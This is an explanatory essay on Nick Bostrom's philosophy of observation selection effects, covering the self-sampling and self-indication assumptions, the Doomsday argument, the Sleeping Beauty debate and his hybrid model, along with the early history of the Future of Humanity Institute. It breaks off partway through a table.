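# Nick Bostrom's Work on Observation Selection Effects in the Early Years of the Future of Humanity Institute

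## Observation selection effects and their place in the institute's early research

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observer. The study of these effects, often called anthropic reasoning, draws on philosophy and probability theory and has applications in cosmology, evolutionary biology and the estimation of extinction risk. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, published a general theory of the subject in 2002. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that closed in 2024. In the institute's early years he continued to work on the theory and applied it to new questions.

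*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) introduces selection effects with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any small fish. If the net's holes are wide enough for small fish to escape, the catch doesn't help answer the question, because it would look the same whether the pond had many small fish or none. The same catch from a net that sampled the pond fairly would be good evidence that small fish are rare.

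An observer's own existence can bias evidence, much as a wide-holed net biases a sample of fish. The evolution of intelligent life on Earth does not show that it evolves easily on similar planets, because however rarely it evolves, any observer will come from a planet where it did. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life arose on its planet. All of them answer yes, so the survey does not reveal how many planets failed to produce it. However, if a hypothesis makes intelligent life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere, the existence of any observer counts against that hypothesis.

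### Self-locating belief and self-sampling

The difficult cases involve self-locating (or indexical) beliefs, which are about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Someone who has memorised the encyclopaedia can still be unsure whether today is Monday. Bostrom treats such beliefs in the usual Bayesian way. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in that claim given the evidence just learned. The rule assumes that the person has gained information and lost none, an assumption that is harmless in most of science but causes problems in these cases.

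Bostrom adds the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) to this framework. Under SSA, one should reason as if one were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. The assumption does not specify who belongs to that class. Bostrom treats SSA purely as advice about credences. It does not require believing that a random draw took place, and he rules out a "time-travelling stochastic stork" that would have carried one out.

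Bostrom's simplest argument for the self-sampling assumption (SSA) imagines a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should have credence 0.9 that his own cell is blue. His scientific argument starts from the fact that if the universe is large and random enough, then somewhere a black hole or a chance collision of molecules will produce a brain having any possible experience. The accepted theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but even a theory that puts it at 3.1 would then imply that somebody will seem to measure 2.7. Without a further rule, the measurement could not favour either theory. SSA supplies that rule. If the 3.1 theory were true, only a tiny, deluded minority of observers would read 2.7, so a person who reads 2.7 has strong evidence against that theory.

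### The Doomsday argument

Applied to the human species, SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity is likely to die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed this first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie put the argument into print in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott independently found a version in 1993. Gott predicted how long a thing will last from its age alone. Bostrom rejects that version because it ignores everything else we know about the thing. For example, someone who has the explosives to destroy Stonehenge and plans to use them tonight should not infer from its age that it will last thousands more years. Bostrom examines Leslie's version at length, since it takes prior knowledge into account.

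The mechanism can be illustrated with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to a million. A coin toss decides which urn you draw from. If you draw ball number 7, you should be about 99.999% confident that you have the small urn, because the chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one.

The Doomsday argument puts people in place of balls:

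1. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and ignore every other possibility.
2. Ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids, diseases and so on gives the small total a prior credence of 10% and the large total 90%.
3. Number all humans in order of birth. Our own birth rank is about 100 billion.
4. By SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the probability of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. The first is a thousand times the second.
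5. Conditionalize on the rank:

$$P(\text{small}\mid\text{rank})=\frac{0.1\times\frac{1}{200\text{ billion}}}{0.1\times\frac{1}{200\text{ billion}}+0.9\times\frac{1}{200\text{ trillion}}}=\frac{100}{100.9}\approx 0.99$$

The probability of the small total has risen from 10% to about 99%. (Bostrom's own example uses a prior of 5% and a birth rank of 60 billion, and gives 98%.) The precise rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, but the starting credence does. Someone who began by giving the small total one chance in a million would finish at about one in a thousand, so the argument shifts credences towards early extinction without proving that extinction is near. Leslie, who accepted the argument, concluded that people should work harder to reduce the risks.

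One reply, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), cancels the shift exactly. Under SIA, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. In the example, the large total is a thousand times the small one, so SIA lowers your credence in the small total from 10% to about 0.01% before you consider your birth rank. Your birth rank then multiplies the odds of the small total by a thousand, which returns your credence to 10%. According to notes in the *Preprint archive* on the book's companion website, the idea came from the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks, and Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page made the cancellation explicit with a calculation in 1994.

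Bostrom rejects SIA because of its implications when no birth rank is available to cancel its effect. In his story of the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two that are equally plausible on physical grounds. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. Worse, SIA would make anyone who gave an infinite universe any chance certain that the universe is infinite. Both objections appeal to intuitions about what reasoning alone can settle, and neither shows that SIA is incoherent. The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA in 2002 and accepted the philosopher's conclusion.

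### How *Anthropic Bias* tries to avoid the conclusion

Bostrom had rejected SIA, so he needed another way to stop the argument, and he looked for one in a small model he calls Incubator. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard; on tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone created knows the set-up and spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror.

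In the dark, each person has credence 1/2 in heads. Each can work out that his beard is certain to be black if the coin landed tails and has a 1/2 probability of being black if it landed heads. So when the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black, conditionalization seems to raise his credence in tails to 2/3. This is a small version of the Doomsday argument, because he finds himself in a position that somebody would have occupied either way and concludes that the others probably do not exist.

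Bostrom objects that as well as learning something, the man has had something he knew stop being true. In the dark he knew that he was, at that moment, ignorant of his beard colour. The rule of conditionalization does not account for such changes. To track them, Bostrom applies self-sampling to agent-parts. An agent-part is one stretch of an observer's life, such as a single awakening or one of these hours; Bostrom's own term in the book is "observer-moment". Each agent-part reasons as if it were a random member of its reference class, and different agent-parts may use different classes.

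If all agent-parts belong to a single reference class, tails still gets 2/3, because one of the two agent-parts knows that it has a black beard on tails, while only one of four does on heads. If the agent-part who has seen his black beard instead counts only agent-parts with that same knowledge, every member of his class has a black beard whichever way the coin fell. Seeing the beard then favours neither outcome, and heads keeps its credence of 1/2. Bostrom generalises this in what he calls the Observation Equation. For each possible agent-part that shares the evidence, the equation divides the prior probability of its world by the number of members of its reference class in that world. It then adds up the results for each hypothesis and compares the totals.

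The equation does not specify which reference class to use. Bostrom shows that the narrowest class, in which an agent-part counts only those it cannot tell apart from itself, is too narrow. It would undo the solution to the cosmological puzzle, because every sufficiently large universe contains somebody with exactly our evidence, and the class would include only such observers. The widest class, which includes every agent-part, brings back the Doomsday argument. Bostrom allows that reasonable people may choose different classes between these extremes, much as Bayesians allow them to hold different prior credences.

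Bostrom's verdict on the argument follows from this latitude. To reach 99%, we have to include people of the far future in our own reference class, though they may have very different concerns and perhaps minds running on different hardware. Nobody is required to include them, so he calls the argument "non-compelling", especially in its more ambitious forms. He grants that it has more force against the specific hypothesis that vast numbers of people *very like us* are still to come. This does not refute the argument, because a reader who finds the wide class natural is still left with the 99%, and the theory provides no independent test that could show this choice to be wrong. Bostrom acknowledges this on the book's last page, where he lists the reference class among the matters that remain mysterious.

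### The papers that followed

Bostrom's annotated list, *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, gives the order of the papers that followed. In late 2002, the *Journal of Philosophy* published his argument that cosmology needs a rule such as SSA. Two papers appeared in 2003: a summary of the theory's difficulties in the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*, and a reply to Olum, written with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, that argues against SIA. In 2005, he and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* that corrects an estimate of cosmic catastrophe risk to account for the fact that we must have survived to make it.

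Any rule for counting agent-parts needs a way to determine when there are two of them. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. The physical facts do not settle this, since everyone agrees that there are two brains doing the same thing. Bostrom argues that there are two experiences. The answer matters morally, because if a copy of a brain in severe pain added no further pain, there would seem to be nothing wrong with making the copy. He also argues that when computations run on unreliable parts or with varying degrees of parallelism, the number of identical experiences can in some cases be a fraction, which would mean that a reference class need not have a whole number of members.

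Bostrom's paper on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is, appeared in print in 2007. That year he also contributed a chapter on self-sampling in infinite spacetimes to the collection *Universe or Multiverse?*. SSA compares shares of observers, but if infinitely many observers measure 2.7 kelvin and infinitely many others measure 3.1, counting them doesn't give a share. Bostrom had set this problem aside in his earlier book, remarking that the answer might have to use densities of agent-parts in space.

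In *Where Are They?*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Bostrom (2008) explained to a wider audience why he hoped that probes to Mars would find no life. We see no trace of other civilisations, so at least one step between dead matter and a species that spreads through the galaxy must be extremely hard. He calls this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, perhaps in the origin of life itself, or it may lie ahead, in which case most civilisations at our stage die out. If life had started independently on Mars, its origin could hardly be the hard step, and a filter still ahead of us would become more probable. We could not have learned this from life on Earth, because we had to find life on our own planet however hard its origin was, but we do not have to find it on Mars. Microbes that had travelled from one planet to the other on a meteorite would not count as evidence, because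 they would not show that life had started twice. The last paper in the series, which he wrote with Ćirković and Anders Sandberg, appeared in 2010 and deals with past catastrophes that we cannot see in the record.

### The institute around them

These papers were a small part of FHI's work. The fullest history is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by a long-serving staff member who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute began in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology writer James Martin. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, the director. The European Union funded its first major project, ENHANCE (2006 to 2008), on the ethics of human enhancement. Besides enhancement and other new technologies, the institute took up global catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for reasoning well about very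 uncertain things. Artificial intelligence became a major focus only after 2010.

Observation selection effects fell under the institute's work on method, and the extinction papers connected them to risk. Money was short, and Sandberg recalls that the staff felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. He counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, of which only a handful concern observation selection. He also says that Bostrom brought the subject with him. The dates of the Sleeping Beauty paper support this. *Synthese* received *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) on 8 April 2005, before the institute was running, and accepted it a year later. It appeared online in June 2006 and in print in 2007.

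## Why Bostrom rejects both standard answers to Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her briefly on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the awakening. Next they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell this awakening from Monday's. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin lands heads?

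The puzzle resembles Bostrom's Incubator, except that the coin determines how often one person wakes rather than how many people exist. Robert Stalnaker gave it its name after learning of similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and game theorists were discussing closely related problems by 1997. It became famous through an exchange between the philosophers Adam Elga and David Lewis. Elga answered 1/3 and Lewis answered 1/2, but Bostrom thinks both are wrong.

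### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argues as follows:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. She would know that she was in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and differ only in what day it is. She should then find them equally likely, so P(T1) = P(T2).
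2. It makes no difference whether the researchers toss the coin before or after the Monday awakening. Suppose they toss it after.
3. Suppose Beauty learned that it was Monday. Heads would then be one outcome of a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2.
4. Her credence after learning that it is Monday should equal her earlier credence on the supposition that it is Monday. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, which means that P(H1) = P(T1).
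5. All three credences are equal and add up to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

Bostrom denies the result of step 4, that Beauty's credence in heads given Monday is 1/2 before anyone tells her the day. He agrees with step 3, which concerns what she should think after she is told. He thinks only intuition supports the 1/2 in step 4, and he considers two principles that might support it better.

Lewis's Principal Principle requires your credences to match what you take the objective chances to be, so you should have credence 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis made an exception for people with "inadmissible" information, which bears on the outcome other than through its chances, as an oracle's prophecy would. Bostrom argues that information about one's own location may be inadmissible too. On Lewis's theory, chances summarise patterns of particular facts in the world but leave out where in the world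 anyone is, so a person who knows the chances may still lack something relevant. The principle cannot solve the puzzle, because we would have to solve it first to tell whether Beauty's information is admissible.

The second is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, if you know what credence you will later have in a claim, you should have that credence now. A defender of 1/3 might say that on Monday Beauty is about to learn the day and settle on 1/2, so she should already have that credence supposing it is Monday. Bostrom answers that the principle fails wherever someone forgets or may have forgotten. For example, after a dry day reading in the garden, he may know that in a year he will have credence 1/2 that it rained that day, but that gives him no reason to doubt his memory now. Even on Monday, Beauty cannot rule out that the drug has already erased an awakening.

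Elga can't easily appeal to the Reflection Principle in any case, because he presents his own answer as a counterexample to it. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that on Monday, before she has taken the drug, it will be 1/3. Monton (2002) used van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting to find a gap in Elga's argument, although he went on to accept 1/3 as the answer.

### What else the 1/3 view implies

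None of this shows that step 4 is false. Bostrom argues that it is by applying the same reasoning to Extreme Sleeping Beauty, in which the researchers wake Beauty on a million further days if the coin lands tails. Elga's steps give equal credence to 1,000,002 possibilities, only one of which involves heads. Beauty would therefore have to give heads a credence of 1/1,000,002, which seems far too confident about a fair coin that nobody has tossed.

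Someone convinced by Elga's steps might accept this number, so Bostrom removes the repeated awakenings in Beauty and Doppelganger. The researchers never wake Beauty again after Monday, but if the coin lands tails, they create another person and wake that person on Tuesday in a state that feels exactly like Beauty's. Elga has argued elsewhere that agent-parts who cannot tell which of them they are should divide their credence equally, even if they belong to different people. With that principle, the same steps give a credence of 1/3 in heads. With a million doppelgangers, they give 1/1,000,002.

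The argument also works without a coin. Suppose the researchers create the million doppelgangers only if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and Beauty starts with credence 1/2 that it is. On waking, she should become almost certain that the digit is even, though she hasn't calculated it. In general, if a hypothesis with a prior credence of 1/2 implies N doppelgangers and its rival implies none, her credence in the rival falls to 1/(N + 2).

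This is very close to SIA, the assumption that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. It differs only in that the 1/3 view counts agent-parts who cannot tell themselves apart. Bostrom can therefore use his story of the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to it. If one physical theory implies a trillion times as many agent-parts in exactly your state as another, a follower of Elga should be as sure of that theory as the philosopher was and see as little point in testing it by experiment.

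Bostrom adds that cosmologists were in nearly this situation at the time. On the standard Big Bang model, with some assumptions about the shape of space, the universe is infinite unless its energy density exceeds a critical value. Measurements put the density very close to that value, and astronomers were trying to improve them. In an infinite universe, infinitely many agent-parts would almost certainly be in your exact state. So the 1/3 view, like SIA, would already make us certain that the universe is infinite, and the measurements would be a waste of money. Even two centuries of overwhelming evidence for a finite universe could not change our minds. Bostrom says anyone who believes this should be willing to bet on the measurements at practically any odds.

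In 2005, Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton proposed a way to keep 1/3 for Beauty without siding with the philosopher, by treating repeated awakenings and duplicated people differently. On their view, the 1/3 answer holds when one person wakes several times but not when a person is duplicated, so it implies nothing about the number of observers in the cosmos. Bostrom replies that Extreme Sleeping Beauty involves only one person, so their distinction doesn't help there. He also thinks one could invent a case in which the truth of a physical theory affects how many awakenings a single person should expect, though he grants that it might be less realistic. If the distinction holds up, his objection from real cosmology doesn't apply to the 1/3 view, and only the invented cases count against it.

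### Olum's defence of the philosopher

A bolder reply is that the philosopher is right. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. In his main example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under SIA, your credence in tails should be 0.99 before you look at your room number, and should return to 1/2 if you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

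To support this, Olum compares two experiments that draw on a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether she needs ten people or a thousand, then picks them at random. If she picks you, you have good evidence that she needed a thousand. In the second, she has guaranteed you a place however the coin lands, so your taking part is no evidence of how it landed. Olum argues that creation is like the first experiment, because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way. The guarantee in the second can cover only ten people, so the other 990 would have to reason differently. He says that to reject SIA, you must suppose that God was bound to create *you*.

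Bostrom also finds an odd jump in credence when SIA is rejected. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller, known number on heads. If that number is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. If it is one, someone who rejects SIA has credence 1/2 in heads. Under SIA, the credence rises gradually from zero as the number grows.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally likely, but he doubts that they do. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you put the chance of payment below 10%. You would also refuse if he promised ten million dollars, so you must put the chance of that payment below one in ten million. Your credence falls at least in proportion to the sum promised. Perhaps a theory's prior probability likewise falls in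 proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the larger universe's advantage in observers.

In their 2003 reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković object that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, which is not the same as preferring theories with less matter. Cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe, and many think it is infinite. They then change the thought experiment so that Olum's lower prior for larger universes cannot help. The two theories agree about the size of the cosmos, but one makes observers a trillion times as common. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand that the experiment will favour the crowded theory, and he loses. The experiment misleads only one time in a million, but he began with odds of a trillion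 to one in favour of the crowded theory, so he still gives the other theory only one chance in a million of being true and willingly bets again.

The philosopher looks foolish partly because the story's experiment has an invented result that goes against the philosopher. Someone who accepts SIA will say that this result was a trillion-to-one surprise and that the philosopher would have won in most such cases. The two sides therefore still disagree about whether it is reasonable to be so confident before the experiment.

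Monton tried a different defence of SIA in 2003. According to the *Preprint archive*, he argued that the Doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank, so that coming from Earth would by itself favour the smaller universe and offset the philosopher's reasoning. In a note in the archive, Bostrom objects that every observer comes from some planet, so everyone would have this reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their evidence.

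### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 with a short argument. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. She already knows that she will wake, so waking teaches her nothing relevant, and her credence should stay at 1/2. She divides the remaining half equally between T1 and T2. If somebody then tells her that it is Monday, she rules out T2 and conditionalizes:

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{Monday})=\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/4}=\frac{2}{3}$$

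Lewis accepted this. He explained that when Beauty learns it is Monday, she gains evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it yet.

Bostrom uses this explanation to challenge the first half of the argument. Lewis agreed with Elga that the timing of the toss does not matter, so the researchers can toss the coin just before Beauty wakes on Monday. If "the future" means the time after the toss, she learns on waking that she is in it. Lewis allows evidence about her location to change her credence when she learns the day, but gives no reason why it cannot do so when she wakes. His claim that she learns nothing relevant on waking is therefore an unsupported assumption. This objection undermines Lewis's argument for 1/2 but does not show that 1/2 is wrong.

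### Beauty the High Roller

The stronger objection concerns the rise to 2/3. In Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Lewis's 1/2 view implies that Beauty should have credence 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads once she hears that it is Monday. She is then almost certain of heads, just as the 1/3 view made her almost certain of tails before she knew the day.

Bostrom turns this into a bet. On Monday, after Beauty has been awake for an hour, the researchers offer to toss a fair coin ten times. If all ten tosses land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise, she loses $100,000, and they wake her every day, giving her the drug between awakenings, until she has been woken on a million days. They offer the bet only on the first Monday, so she knows what day it is.

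The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. (The paper misprints this as 0.00098%.) At that probability, the bet is worth about minus $99,900 to her, and she is about to refuse it when Lewis's ghost appears in a puff of smoke and tells her to conditionalize. Before she knew the day, she thought that if any toss landed tails, she was almost certainly on one of the many later days. The news that it is Monday rules out nearly all of those possibilities but none of those in which all ten tosses land heads:

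$$P(\text{ten heads}\mid\text{Monday})=\frac{\frac{1}{1024}}{\frac{1}{1024}+\frac{1023}{1024}\times\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}002}}\approx 0.998$$

With a 99.8% chance of winning $1,000 and a 0.2% chance of losing $100,000, the bet looks worth about $800. (The fraction 2/1,000,002 comes from Bostrom's footnote. The story as told suggests one in a million, which would make the bet look worth about $900.) Bostrom thinks it would be crazy to take the ghost's advice.

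This case damages Lewis's view more than Extreme Sleeping Beauty damaged the 1/3 view. Beauty knows exactly when she is, the researchers have not yet tossed the coin, and she makes the bet only once. On Lewis's view, she should still stake $100,000 on ten heads in a row. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, also concluded that Elga's and Lewis's treatments have highly counterintuitive consequences. He conceded that his own alternative has some too, but judged them less bad than Elga's and no worse than Lewis's.

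### The two views today

Most published positions now favour 1/3, according to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, who argues that Lewis's view is inconsistent as well as implausible. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, whichever way the coin lands, and can reason normally in it. The argument then has three steps:

1. In the dream she has learned nothing that bears on the coin, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is still 1/2.
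2. She does not know which day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Her credence in H1 is therefore less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, on which they would have let her sleep. She conditionalizes, just as Lewis would have her do when she learns that it is Monday, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2.

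If she also thinks in the dream that the two days are equally likely and that the day is independent of the coin, each of the four combinations of coin and day gets a probability of 1/4. Ruling out one of them leaves 1/3 for heads.

A defender of Lewis can object that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans answers that the dream gives her no evidence about the coin, so it does not change what she ought to believe on waking. A Beauty who did not dream could also work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. In *Sleeping Beauty* (2024), Ackermans aimed an earlier version of the argument at everyone who answers 1/2, including Bostrom. In the 2026 version, Ackermans explicitly narrows the argument and does not claim to refute people who, like Bostrom, keep the probability of heads at 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

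In the main recent defence of Lewis, *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) concedes that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. He denies that she should simply match her credence to that evidence. Beauty risks losing information, and he asks which way of updating her Sunday beliefs she can expect to make her later beliefs most accurate.

If the coin lands tails, Beauty will hold the same belief twice, on Monday and on Tuesday, so the answer depends on whether we add up the accuracy of both awakenings, which leads to 1/3, or average it, which leads to 1/2. Kierland and Monton had noticed a similar split and thought both methods were defensible. Schwarz argues for averaging with the case of Fred. A machine will teleport Fred to one moon if a coin lands heads, and to two moons, with a copy of him on each, if it lands tails. If we add,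 Fred should wake up more confident of tails although he has learned nothing unexpected. If we average, his credence stays at 1/2. When Beauty later hears that it is Monday, averaging raises her credence in heads to 2/3, as Lewis said. But Schwarz does not defend the ghost's advice. He grants in a footnote that halfing would be problematic in Beauty the High Roller, and says his standard does not support it there.

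Ackermans replies that the result depends on a detail of the set-up. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version they erase it either way, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday. Schwarz's rule then averages over that awakening too and gives 1/3. In Elga's version it gives 3/7. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions and would let a defender of Lewis treat a dreaming Beauty differently. But if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be once she learns that it is Monday, the repaired rule no longer gives 1/2. With a standard measure of accuracy and equal weight on both stages, her credence in heads on waking is about 0.42.

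## The hybrid model and the objections to it

Bostrom agrees with Lewis that Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads when she wakes, and with Elga that she should have credence 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. He calls this combination the hybrid model. Philosophers who give the same two answers are now called double halfers. But conditionalization seems to rule out this combination.

### Five agent-parts instead of three

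The 1/3 view gives a hypothesis extra credence for every further awakening it implies. To remove this advantage, Bostrom lets each possible world keep its prior probability and shares that probability equally among the agent-parts in it that have the same evidence. The heads world contains one awakening and the tails world contains two, so on waking Beauty should have these credences:

$$P(H1)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(T1)=P(T2)=\tfrac14$$

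If tails meant a million further awakenings, the 1/2 probability of tails would be divided among all the tails awakenings. Beauty therefore never becomes nearly certain of tails merely because she is awake, and the model does not support the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning.

The trouble arises when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Lewis gave her the same credences on waking, so her credence in heads given Monday is again 2/3. If she conditionalized, she would follow the advice of Lewis's ghost in the High Roller case. She can't avoid this by setting the conditional credence to 1/2 from the start. She wakes only on Monday in the heads world, so if her credence in heads is 1/2 both overall and given Monday, she must be certain on waking that it is Monday. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), one published account accepts this certainty, but most double halfers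 want her to give Tuesday some credence.

Bostrom escapes by counting the agent-parts again. If the researchers are going to tell Beauty that it is Monday, there are five possible agent-parts and not three:

| | Monday, before the news | Monday, after the news | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | h1 | h1m | asleep |
| Tails | t1 | t1m | t2 |

H1 is the claim "I am now h1", and the other capital letters work in the same way. After the news, Beauty is no longer h1 or t1, so her credence in H1 and in T1 is zero. She has therefore not learned "H1 or T1". She has learned "H1M or T1M", which means that she is one of the two agent-parts who know that it is Monday. The 2/3 was her credence in heads given "H1 or T1", so it does not tell her what to think now. Writing P₊ for her credences after the news, Bostrom replaces the requirement that caused the clash with a corrected one:

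$$P_+(\text{heads}\mid H1M\text{ or }T1M)=\tfrac12$$

Bostrom says that before Beauty heard the news, she had no credence in heads given "H1M or T1M". She was certain at the time that she was neither of those agent-parts, and a credence conditional on something with probability zero is undefined.

Bostrom concludes that the usual statement of conditionalization leaves out a step. When a person receives evidence, she is at a later position in her life than when she was waiting for it. We can ignore this change of position if it has no bearing on the hypothesis, as is the case in nearly all reasoning. Bostrom thinks Sleeping Beauty is an exception. He thought the same of Incubator, where the man stopped being ignorant of his beard's colour when he saw that it was black.

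### Does conditionalization survive?

Darren Bradley, who defends Lewis's answer, objected in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007) that anyone could use this escape. He points out that anyone who learns something also learns that she has learned it. A patient who reads her test results becomes an agent-part who knows them, so by the same reasoning she could ignore what she had thought such results would show. Bostrom would call this an ordinary case in which the change of position is irrelevant. Bradley complains that Bostrom offers no principle for telling ordinary cases from exceptions, and seems to pick whichever answers avoid unwelcome consequences.

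Bradley also asks how Beauty's knowledge of her own state could be evidence about how the coin landed. Suppose she knows that it is Monday but is unsure whether she believes it. Finding out that she does would be evidence about the coin only if the way it landed affected her powers of introspection. If she was never unsure, she finds out nothing. She has no reason to move from 2/3 to 1/2 in either case.

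Ackermans makes a related objection in his 2024 paper. He argues that "today" refers to a whole day, so "today is Monday" expresses the same claim at one o'clock, before Beauty hears the news, as at five past one, after she has heard it. She could consider that claim all along, and she should conditionalize on it as she would on any other. A defender of Bostrom can reply that Beauty has lost a certainty as well as gained one. On waking she was certain that nobody had yet told her the day, which is no longer true. Ackermans's own conditions for ordinary updating require her to keep every earlier certainty, and he can meet those conditions here only by leaving this certainty out of the calculation.

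The corrected requirement shows that Bostrom's two credences are consistent, but only because it no longer connects them. A credence of 2/3 or 9/10 after the news would be just as consistent, so the support for 1/2 has to come from elsewhere. Part of it comes from the High Roller case. The rest can come from the sharing rule, if Beauty applies it afresh after the news. Each world contains exactly one agent-part who knows that it is Monday, so each world keeps its 1/2. Bradley is therefore too harsh when he says that Bostrom has no principle. On this principle, however, Beauty never updates her earlier credences. She goes back each time to the prior probabilities of the worlds and shares them out among the agent-parts in her present state. The result differs from conditionalization only when some world contains several such agent-parts, so we would seldom notice the difference.

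In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, David Builes openly defends this way of reasoning. He starts from the thesis that what you should believe now depends on your present evidence, not on what you believed earlier or which earlier person was you. If that is right, the move from waking to Monday evening breaks no basic rule. Builes also discusses the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's 2013 framework, in which Beauty's credence in heads must rise even when her evidence includes having heard the news. He replies that the framework relies on a principle connecting credences at different times, and he rejects such principles.

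Builes also argues against treating one person's repeated awakenings differently from the awakenings of duplicates, as Kierland and Monton do. Suppose that after tails a surgeon replaces half of Beauty's body before the Tuesday awakening, and Beauty has credence 1/2 that the woman who then wakes will still be her. On such a view, her credence in heads should be 5/12, midway between 1/2 and 1/3. If reading philosophy changed her mind about personal identity, she would have to change her credence about the coin too. The hybrid model avoids this because it counts agent-parts regardless of which person they belong to.

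If applied generally, though, the sharing rule has a problem that Bostrom had already identified in *Anthropic Bias*. The rule is equivalent to his Observation Equation with the narrowest possible reference class, and he rejected that class because it would stop measurements from favouring one cosmological theory over another. He could use a wider class for cosmology and the narrow one for Beauty, but then he would have to justify the difference, and Bradley's objection would apply again.

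### Repeating the experiment

Another objection to the hybrid model is based on long-run frequencies. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of Beauty's awakenings would follow heads. If she bet on heads at even odds every time she woke, she would lose about two thirds of her bets. According to this objection, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/3.

One could reply that the test is unfair, because tails leads to more bets than heads. Bostrom points out that this reply fails for a long series of experiments, in which the proportion of tails awakenings is practically certain in advance. He accepts that Beauty's credence should be 1/3 in such a series and argues that his model already implies it.

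In Bostrom's simplest illustration, which has no coin toss, Beauty lives for three thousand weeks. She wakes once in each odd-numbered week and twice in each even-numbered week, and forgets each awakening. A third of her awakenings fall in odd weeks, so her credence that this is an odd week should be 1/3. All the awakenings actually happen, and she is uncertain only about where she is in the world. The sharing rule divides that one world's probability equally among the awakenings.

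If the original experiment runs twice, in consecutive weeks, the two coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4. "Heads" now means that this week's coin lands heads.

| Coins in weeks 1 and 2 | Awakenings | Credence in each awakening | Total for heads | Total for Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
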